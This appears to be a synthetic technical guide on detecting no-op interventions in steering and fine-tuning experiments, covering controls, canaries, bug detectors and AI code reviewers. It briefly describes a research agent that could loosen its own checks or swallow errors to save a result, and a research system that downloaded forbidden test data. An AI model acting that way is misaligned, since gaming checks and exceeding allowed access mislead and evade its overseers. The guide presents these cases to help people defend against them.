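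A fairer control would use directions made by mixing, in random proportions, the differences between the model's activations on pairs of ordinary prompts. The stream would typically have much larger projections onto these directions than onto directions drawn from the whole space. The agent could then keep the ones with typical projections close to those of the chosen directions.

### Random vectors that work as well as the real one

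In Li and Li's experiments, the random control changed the conclusion for two models. They scored each vector by its net gain, the number of wrong decisions it corrected minus the number of correct decisions it broke:

| Model | Net gain, real vector | Net gain, random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | +55 | +14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +79 | +25 on average, +50 at most |
| Mistral-7B | +12 | +29 on average |

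On Mistral-7B, 17 of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the real one, and so did the real vector with its sign reversed. On Llama-3.1-8B, as many as five of 20 random vectors matched the real one. The hook worked and the score improved, so an agent that compared Mistral-7B only with its baseline would have reported that the vector corrects the model's decisions. Random vectors may improve the score because a model that overuses one action will choose it less often whenever anything disturbs it.

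The Qwen2.5-7B results show why one random vector isn't enough. The ten that Li and Li tried averaged +25, but the best reached +50. For their later experiments, they compared each real vector with 59 random ones and calculated

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{60}$$

where $k$ is the number of random vectors that did at least as well. In all three models that they tested this way, $k$ was zero, so $p$ was 1/60, or about 0.017. With only one random vector, the smallest possible value from this kind of test is 1/2. It takes at least 19 to reach 0.05.

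A random vector is also a weak control, because it doesn't represent any particular concept. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) added a stricter control, a vector for happiness, when testing the effect of a fear vector on a model that identifies unsafe buildings in photographs taken after an earthquake. Without any added vector, the model flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings in the test set. Zhou built the fear vector from emotional photographs that showed no damaged buildings. Adding it raised the number flagged to 28, and subtracting it lowered the number to zero. Neither the happiness vector nor random vectors of the same length had a significant effect.

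The happiness vector helps rule out the possibility that any strong emotion would have the same effect, and the reversed vector extends the dose curve below zero with little extra work. Zhou's results also show that the fear vector made the model more likely to flag buildings in general, but no better at telling which were unsafe. The test set had only 65 buildings, so a modest effect of the happiness vector could have gone unnoticed.

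Some random controls have almost no chance of producing an effect. Zavattari and colleagues changed agents' decisions by shifting the activation's projection onto one direction. They tested random directions only at a milder dose, and these had almost no effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, even the chosen direction changed only 15 of 74 decisions (20%) at that dose, compared with 97% at the strong one.

Even at the milder dose, the random edits were probably much smaller than the real ones. The method sets the projection to its average in cases where the model acted without asking. Along a random direction, that average is nearly the same as in the cases where it asked, so the edit hardly moves the activation. Zavattari and colleagues point this out and say they didn't record the size of the edits. Their control shows that the patching code doesn't change decisions by itself. A control that tests whether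 the direction matters needs random edits that move the activation as far as the real one does, and the program should record both distances.

### Making a research agent run the checks

An agent may not follow a written instruction to run these tests, just as Meiklejohn's song-recognition program didn't follow its own written method. A more reliable approach is to make the results depend on the tests:

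```python
def save_result(score, checks):
    missing = REQUIRED - set(checks)
    failed = [n for n, c in checks.items() if not c["passed"]]
    if missing or failed:
        raise RuntimeError(f"no result saved: {missing}, {failed}")
    write_json({"score": score, "checks": checks})
```

If the agent can edit this function, it can loosen a tolerance or catch the error and carry on. So the function and the tests should be in files that the agent can't change, and a separate launcher should run them. The launcher should also withhold the score when a test fails, because otherwise the agent may write an explanation for a meaningless number.

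Zavattari and colleagues built checks into their experiment. While it collects data, the program verifies, for example, that paired prompts differ only where they should. A run that fails any check produces no data.

Their most valuable check was a canary, a small test meant to reveal a fault early. It gives the model different prompts and checks that the activations at the last token differ. In OLMo-3, they were bit-identical because the code that converted the model for analysis had left one of its attention weights unfilled. Without the canary, the researchers would have trained probes and patched activations on meaningless numbers. They at first excluded OLMo-3 from the study, but after loading it another way, they included it as one of the five model families in their results. They now run the canary before every probe.

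The researchers found another fault in the same study when they noticed that the unedited model didn't behave as it had when they collected the data. The program didn't stop OLMo-3 at the end of its turn, so the first word of the next turn was added to the answer. `ACTION: d1` became `ACTION: d1user`, which the scoring code misread. This made the unedited model look worse than it was and every edit look better. The comparison with the baseline wasn't automatic, though it could have been. After the repair, the unedited model's rates during data collection and evaluation agreed to within eight percentage points in all 13 evaluations. A check with that tolerance would catch a gross error like this one, but it is much looser than a zero-dose test.

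**Test each check on a broken version first.** A check is useful only if it can fail, and the simplest way to find out is to break the experiment on purpose:

```python
assert large_dose_test(steer)

for broken in [no_return, first_sequence_only, wrong_copy]:
    assert not large_dose_test(broken)
```

The three broken versions contain faults described in earlier sections: a hook that doesn't return its edited tensor, one that edits only the first sequence in the batch, and one attached to the wrong copy of the model. If any of them passes the test, the agent has to fix the test before running the experiment.

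One of Zavattari and colleagues' checks shows what can happen without this step. They were using a dictionary of features that other researchers had trained on a model's raw activations, but their own code transformed the activations first. When they checked how well the dictionary reconstructed the activations, the error was 8.65, which was suspicious enough that they investigated. After they found and fixed the fault, the error was still 8.58. The measure was unsuitable for their nearly identical paired prompts, so it was high with or without the fault. Running the check on a correct and a broken version would have shown this at once.

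A test signal should also go through as much of the real experiment as possible. Nadaf measured whether the model's behaviour was unusually insensitive to small weight changes along certain directions by fitting an exponent, which is 2 for an ordinary direction and higher for an unusually flat one. The result was 2.001. To show that the fit could have given a higher number, Nadaf ran it on an artificial curve with an exponent of 4 and got 4.00. But the curve went through only the fitting code, not the model, so, as Nadaf acknowledges, this doesn't show that the method would find a flat direction in the model if one existed.

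**The program should store the measurements with the result.** Recording only "passed" is not enough, because a later reader may want a stricter tolerance. For a steering experiment, the file should include the number of edited tokens, the largest difference at zero dose, the distance the activations moved, and the scores of the positive controls. Zavattari and colleagues checked that their two programs split each prompt into the same tokens, but they didn't save the tokens. An outside audit noted that the check therefore couldn't fully confirm that the replayed text matched the original, and the program now saves the tokens.

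Nadaf's results tables go further and show how much checking each number received. Of 3,829 entries in the study's records, 2,081 are stored values that nobody has recomputed. The records also list failed measurements as undefined. One experiment required a dose at which the model was misaligned but still coherent, but no dose in the tested range met both conditions, so the records contain no value for it. A zero there could easily have been misread later as a null result.

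### What the checks cost, and when they stop working

Suppose the steering experiment has 200 questions, so the baseline and the steered condition need 400 answers. The zero-dose and large-dose tests need no written answers, only a pass over a batch or two. The rest costs more:

| Test | Extra answers |
|---|---|
| Four more doses | 800 |
| Two positive controls | 400 |
| Nineteen random vectors | 3,800 |

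That adds 5,000 answers, more than twelve times the size of the original experiment. Li and Li ran 65 conditions per model in their later experiments, and 59 of them used random vectors.

An agent doesn't have to run all of these checks every time. The zero-dose and large-dose tests take little enough compute to include in every run. The positive controls test the setup, so an agent can reuse one pair for many vectors until the model, software or scoring changes. The random vectors are needed only when there is an effect to explain, so a null result needs at most 1,200 extra answers. Fine-tuning takes more compute because each random control is another training run, but a few training steps are enough to test whether the intervention reaches the weights.

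The bigger risk is a check that always passes. Zavattari and colleagues included a check for false alarms from the program that judged the agents' decisions. They wrote it for a language-model judge, but the experiment used a fixed rule, which could never trigger it. Although they disclose this, an agent that sees only a list of passed checks would count this one as evidence.

Checks can also stop working after a change to the code. For example, a large-dose test may keep loading the model with Transformers after the experiment has moved to vLLM. The test will still pass, but it will no longer test the model that writes the answers. The launcher should repeat the tests on the broken versions whenever the code or a library changes.

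A check can miss an error if it repeats that error. Nadaf recomputed 24 of the study's main numbers from the original files, and all 24 matched. But as Nadaf notes, if the program had attached the wrong label to an answer, the recomputation would have repeated the mistake and the numbers would still have matched.

A check can also fail too often. If small GPU differences keep stopping good runs, someone will raise the tolerance, and the check may then miss a real fault. It is better to set the tolerance beforehand, using the differences between several baseline runs, and then confirm that the broken versions still fail.

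Even when these five tests work, they can miss a hook attached one layer too late. Such a hook can match the baseline at zero dose, change the logits at a large dose and produce a smooth curve in between. The random vectors won't reveal the mistake either, because the same code adds them at the same wrong layer. The launcher therefore also needs to run the tests of layer and position, including the patches with a known result.

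## Deciding whether a finished null result is real

Many experiments finish without any of these tests. An agent that inherits such an experiment might have a table that shows no difference, the code, and some logs. It has to decide whether the intervention took effect before it can believe the result.

### Four comparisons

**Compare the saved answers item by item.** This needs no new run, and the pattern of differences suggests what happened.

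| Steered answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Identical to the baseline's, with greedy decoding | A no-op, or a change too small to alter any chosen token |
| Identical, with random sampling and different seeds | The program reused saved answers |
| Different at regular intervals, such as every eighth question | A partial intervention |
| Different about as often as in two baseline runs | Unclear |
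| Different much more often than that | The intervention took effect |

In the last case, the agent should count the changes in each direction. Suppose steering changes a model's response from an answer to "I don't know" on 43 questions, and from "I don't know" to an answer on 40 others. The total number of "I don't know" responses rises by only three, even though steering changed the result on 83 questions.

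Random sampling makes this comparison much less useful. If a model admits ignorance 30% of the time on each question, two independent baseline runs will disagree on 42% of the questions on average (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

**The agent repeats the earlier logit test on one prompt**, using the engine that produced the results. One prompt is enough if it runs in a full batch and isn't first in the batch, because a faulty hook may steer only the first sequence. For fine-tuning, the agent compares the logits of the base model with those of the model that the evaluation loaded.

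**Rerun at an extreme dose.** Together with the logits at the original dose, this separates a missing intervention from a weak one:

| Original dose | Extreme dose | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same logits as baseline | Same logits as baseline | No-op |
| Same logits as baseline | Different logits | The code works, but the original dose was too weak |
| Different logits | No further change | The program ignores or caps the dose |
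| Different logits | Much larger change | The intervention reaches the output |

**Find the first place where the two runs should differ.** If the logits match at every dose, something is blocking the intervention. Where to start looking depends on the experiment:

| Intervention | First difference to expect |
|---|---|
| Dropout or a new loss formula | Loss at the first training step, with the same seed and batch |
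| Learning rate | Weights after the first step that uses the new rate |
| New training data | Tokens in the first batch |
| Steering | Input to the layer after the hook |
| System message | Tokens that the model receives |
| Search tool | Log of tool calls |

If that difference is missing, the fault is earlier, in the settings or in code that never ran. If it is present, the agent can check halfway between that point and the score, and keep halving the distance. With six links from request to score, this takes two or three measurements.

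An intervention that passes all four comparisons may still act at the wrong layer or position, so the agent also needs to run the patches with a known result. Sometimes the agent can't rerun the experiment because a company has retired the model or nobody saved the weights. Then, if the saved answers don't show whether the intervention took effect, the agent should report that it can't tell.

### A steering experiment with identical answers

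The Hugging Face forum thread *Dual-Phase Softmax Steering on Llama-2 Residual Stream Yields Identical POPE Results* shows how hard a finished null result can be to interpret. The developer who started it used LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images. In the POPE benchmark, such models are asked whether an object is in a picture, and they tend to say yes too often. The developer tried to correct this by increasing the model's attention to the picture.

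At layers 10 to 27, the code measured $h$, the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the picture. If $h$ was below a target $\tau$, the code computed $g$, the gradient of $h$ with respect to the residual stream, and added a step in that direction:

$$\theta = \alpha\, c\, g, \qquad c = \min\!\left(0.5,\ \frac{\tau - h}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + 10^{-6}}\right)$$

This was the right token to edit for a yes-or-no answer, but the steered answers were identical to the baseline's, even with $\alpha$ at 4 and $\tau$ at 0.5.

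The developer had three theories. The normalisation at the start of each layer might shrink the gradient until the step was negligible. The code computed its own attention keys, which might not match the ones in the model's cache. Or later layers might cancel the change.

The reply pointed out that identical answers could mean either that the steering never affected the computation or that it raised attention to the picture without changing the answer. To distinguish these, it suggested running the prompt once, without generating text or using the cache, and comparing the scores for "yes" and "no" with and without steering. If the scores matched to within numerical noise on many questions, the steering probably never affected the computation. If the scores changed but the answers didn't, the steering was aimed at the wrong thing or too loosely.

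According to the reply, a no-op was most likely, mainly because the code's copy of the attention calculation might not match the model's. For example, the copy left out the attention mask, which hides some positions from a token. But the last prompt token can attend to every position, and the code ran one question at a time without padding, so the missing mask should have made no difference to the first word. The reply also listed the code's fixed positions for the picture as a possible fault. The posted prompt has only a few tokens before the picture, so those positions would be off by only a few out of 576. In general, a faulty copy of the attention calculation would point the step in a poor direction, but the code would still add the step.

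The posted code suggests another possibility, the cap of 0.5 on $c$. The following numbers are an illustration and not a diagnosis, because the thread doesn't report the size of the gradient. Suppose the gradient's length was 0.01 and the attention share was 0.1 below the target. The formula would then call for

$$c = \frac{0.1}{0.01^2 + 10^{-6}} \approx 990$$

The code would use 0.5 instead, so the step would be about 2,000 times too small. With $\alpha$ at 1, the step would have a length of 0.005 instead of 9.9 and would raise the attention share by about 0.00005 instead of 0.1.

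Neither of the developer's adjustments would have helped much. Raising $\tau$ has no effect once the cap applies, and raising $\alpha$ to 4 would still leave the step about 500 times too small. Rounding could also erase part of the step, because the model ran in a 16-bit format. A step of 0.005 spread evenly over 4,096 numbers changes each by about 0.00008, which is lost to rounding when the program adds it to any number of 0.25 or more.

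A step this small might not move the logits by more than numerical noise, so it could look like a no-op in the reply's test. Rerunning at an extreme dose would distinguish a tiny step from a missing one. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, the step in this illustration would have a length of 50, and if the logits still didn't move, the edit wasn't reaching the model. Printing each step's length next to the residual stream's would be even quicker.

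The developer later wrote that the advice about normalisation and the cache had helped pinpoint the problem, but never said what the problem was. The rest of the thread is about where in a layer to add the vector. The thread contains no logits, corrected code or new scores, so readers can't tell whether the original experiment was a no-op, too weak, or a real test of an idea that doesn't work.

### What automatic detectors catch

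Several tools look for silent bugs automatically, most of them by examining a single model or training run. A no-op runs exactly like a healthy baseline, so such a tool should flag no-ops about as often as it falsely flags baselines.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a library that runs 18 checks on a PyTorch model and a single batch, usually in about a second. It checks, for example, that one optimizer step changes every trainable weight and that every input affects the output. On 191 models from families that Gwardys hadn't used in development, the library detected 78% of injected bugs, compared with 48% for a monitor that checked for symptoms such as exploding gradients during training.

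As a control, Gwardys also attached a hook that changed nothing. The torchtest2 library reported a failure for 11 of 190 models with this hook and 11 of 191 without it. That is correct for a tool that looks for defects, since a model with an idle hook works normally. But a steering hook that doesn't return its edited tensor is also idle, so torchtest2 would pass it.

The library does catch no-ops that leave some part of the model or its input unused. In an earlier test on 103 models, it detected 96% of cases where the learning rate was zero and 93% of cases where the model ignored its attention mask. It also found that the versions of YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant in Hugging Face's library ignore the mask, so any experiment that changed the mask in one of them would be a no-op.

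TrainCheck, which Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present in *Training with Confidence*, checks the training run instead of the model. It learns rules from training programs that work and applies them to new runs. One rule is that a call to the optimizer must change the weights. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step, while existing methods caught only two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). Jiang and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, blame missed errors on the usual practice of monitoring coarse, noisy signals at intervals.

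TrainCheck can catch an error in which an intervention took effect only partly. During the training of BLOOM-176B, a large language model, the software was supposed to clip gradients (limit their size), but for some layers it did so on only the first GPU. Copies of the same weights on different GPUs drifted apart, but the loss looked normal, and the developers took ten days to notice. TrainCheck catches this by checking that those copies stay equal. Jiang and colleagues also describe a compiled model that stopped learning altogether because PyTorch lacked a guard for the case where a program runs the model forward without training on the result.

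The two tools overlap very little. Gwardys examined the 18 errors that TrainCheck's developers had released and found that 15 could not be caught by any tool that tests a model before training. Those 15 were in places such as the training loop, the compiler or the communication between GPUs. Gwardys could reproduce two of the other three, and torchtest2 gave a warning for both.

TrainCheck's rules describe healthy training in general, so they don't cover what a particular experiment was meant to change. If dropout stays at 0.1 instead of being set to 0.3, the optimizer still changes the weights, and the weights still match across GPUs. Catching that fault requires a rule that dropout must be 0.3, which only the experimenter can supply.

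Jahan and colleagues took a third approach with DEFault++, a classifier that measures each part of a transformer during fine-tuning. It predicts whether a run is faulty and, if so, which component is responsible and why. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.826 for models that read a whole text at once and 0.909 for models that generate text. A tool with fixed rules about training symptoms scored 0.284 and 0.427 respectively. DEFault++ also detected eight of 11 real faults, including the bypassed adapters in Diffusers, which it identified from their unusually small updates.

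DEFault++ would probably miss most other no-ops because of its training data. Jahan and colleagues injected 4,096 faults into small models and discarded the 1,318 that didn't measurably change performance. The healthy examples were runs that scored about the same as an unmodified model. A no-op also scores about the same, so the classifier has learned to label such runs healthy.

Jahan and colleagues checked that each fault was in place, yet they discarded nearly a third because they had no detectable effect. In models that generate text, the share was 45%. This supports the idea that a working intervention often gives a null result. Not all of these were true nulls, though. A fault counted as having an effect only if all five repeated runs moved in the expected direction, so the test missed weak effects. For faults that used hooks, the check confirmed where the hook was attached but not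 that it changed anything, so a few may have changed nothing.

Jahan and colleagues also asked 21 people to choose repairs for four faults. They chose correctly 57.1% of the time from the logs and other evidence alone, and 83.3% when they also had a diagnosis from DEFault++. None of the faults was a no-op, but one was a misplaced intervention that applied a restricted form of attention to the wrong layers. The diagnosis helped less with that fault, which five of nine people repaired correctly without it and eight of 12 with it. The participants also knew that they were looking at a fault, whereas someone with a plausible null result first has to suspect a fault.

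### What AI reviewers catch

An experimenter can also ask a language model to read the code and logs. Two studies from 2026 measured how well this works, but neither tested it on experiments in which the intervention never took effect.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026) built a research system that saves every step of its work, along with audit agents that can search those records and rerun analyses. They took 50 claims from a finished project and altered 25 to make the results look better. The best auditor found the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the full records, but only 0.268 when it had just the report.

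They then gave eight people an hour to find errors that the researchers had planted in a paper. Four had an audit agent, and 14 of the 33 problems they reported matched planted errors. The other four had only the paper and the code, and one of their 21 reported problems matched.

In both tests, the planted errors made the report disagree with the code or the records. With a no-op, the program produced 31%, the log contains 31%, and the report gives the same figure, so an auditor that compares them will find nothing wrong. Good records would still make the four comparisons much easier.

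*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested a case closer to this problem, in which the log, the results file and the report all contained the same wrong number. Dong created 25 such cases by altering correct results, for example by multiplying them by 1,000. A program that traced each reported number to its source flagged none of them, although it caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own files. A language model flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the correct result from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000.

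Checking a result against a value worked out by hand won't catch most no-ops, because nobody can work out, for example, how often a steered model should admit ignorance. Rerunning the code exposed most of Dong's altered results because the program had never produced those numbers, but it can't expose a no-op, because the program did produce the null result.

To find a no-op by reading, a reviewer has to spot the faulty line of code. Dong's tests on defective programs are therefore more relevant. The reviewer read each program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if any reading raised a serious problem:

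| Code under review | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General programs | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Scientific code, with the whole problem as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, with one step as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% |

The defective general programs were hard cases that had already passed one set of tests. Both rows use the same scientific code. Dong changed only the task description, which cut false alarms by nearly half but also lowered the share of defects found.

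At these rates, a clean review is weak evidence that an experiment has no no-op. Suppose that 10% of experiments contain a no-op and that reviewers detect no-ops at the same rate as faults in general programs. A clean review then lowers the probability of a no-op only from 10% to 8.5%, while a flag from the reviewer raises it to 17%. With the rates for single steps of scientific code, the probability is 4.5% after a clean review and 18% after a flag.

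Asking the reviewer a more specific question may help. In an exploratory comparison, Dong added one instruction to look for what the visible tests don't cover, and the number of defective programs flagged in one reading rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. Flags on correct programs may have risen as well. For a steering experiment, the agent could ask the reviewer which object has the hook and which object generates the answers. The reply should point to two lines of code, and a logit comparison can then confirm whether the steering takes effect.

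### Correcting the record after a no-op

When an agent discovers that an intervention never ran, it should **withdraw the conclusion without reversing it**. The claim that steering doesn't work loses its support, but the discovery is no evidence that steering works. With the invented rates from the earlier calculation (half of all hypotheses true, 80% power), a valid null result lowers the probability that a hypothesis is true from 50% to about 17%. Finding that the intervention never ran returns it to 50%, so after fixing the bug the agent has no more reason to expect an effect than it had before the experiment.

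The agent then repairs the code, confirms that the logits change, and reruns the experiment at the originally planned dose and sample size, rather than adjusting the experiment until a difference appears. If the repair changed code that both conditions share, the agent also reruns the baseline.

The same fault may affect other experiments. The agent should search for every result that used the faulty function, including apparent improvements.

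**Later decisions** that relied on the false null result also need rechecking, even if some turn out to be right for other reasons. The agent may have dropped a hypothesis, moved to another layer or deleted a component that seemed to contribute nothing.

This is much easier with saved states of the project. In one of Queen and colleagues' projects, an audit agent found that the research system had downloaded test data it was not supposed to see. The researchers restored the project to its state after the fifth round, blocked the download and reran the work from there. Later audits found no further access to the test data. The same method would work for a no-op, although this fault wasn't one.

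The old result should stay in the records, marked as invalid with the reason, so that readers can understand later decisions based on it. New experiments must no longer be able to use the files behind it. Meiklejohn's leftover files show that removing a project folder may not be enough.

### What to include in a report of a null result

For the invented steering experiment, a useful report could be this short:

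> Steering at layer 20 with a dose of 0.2 changed the rate of admitting ignorance from 30% to 31% (90 and 93 of 300 questions). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6 to +8 percentage points. The hook edited the activations at the last prompt token and every later token that the model processed, and it moved the input to layer 21 by the intended distance. It changed the first-word logits on all 300 questions. Instructing the model to admit ignorance raised the rate to 74%. A refusal vector, applied with the same steering code, raised refusals from 2% to 81%. The experiment covered one model, one layer and one dose.

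The confidence interval shows which effects remain possible. These results are consistent with a true rise of five points but not with one of 16. The edited tokens, the distance and the logits are the manipulation checks, and the instruction and the refusal vector are the two positive controls.

The agent should report any of these measurements that it skipped, because readers may otherwise assume that they passed. It should also report any no-op that it found and fixed, since other people may be using the same code. It should attach the saved answers from both conditions and the exact version of the code, so that a reader who doubts the result can compare the answers without running anything.
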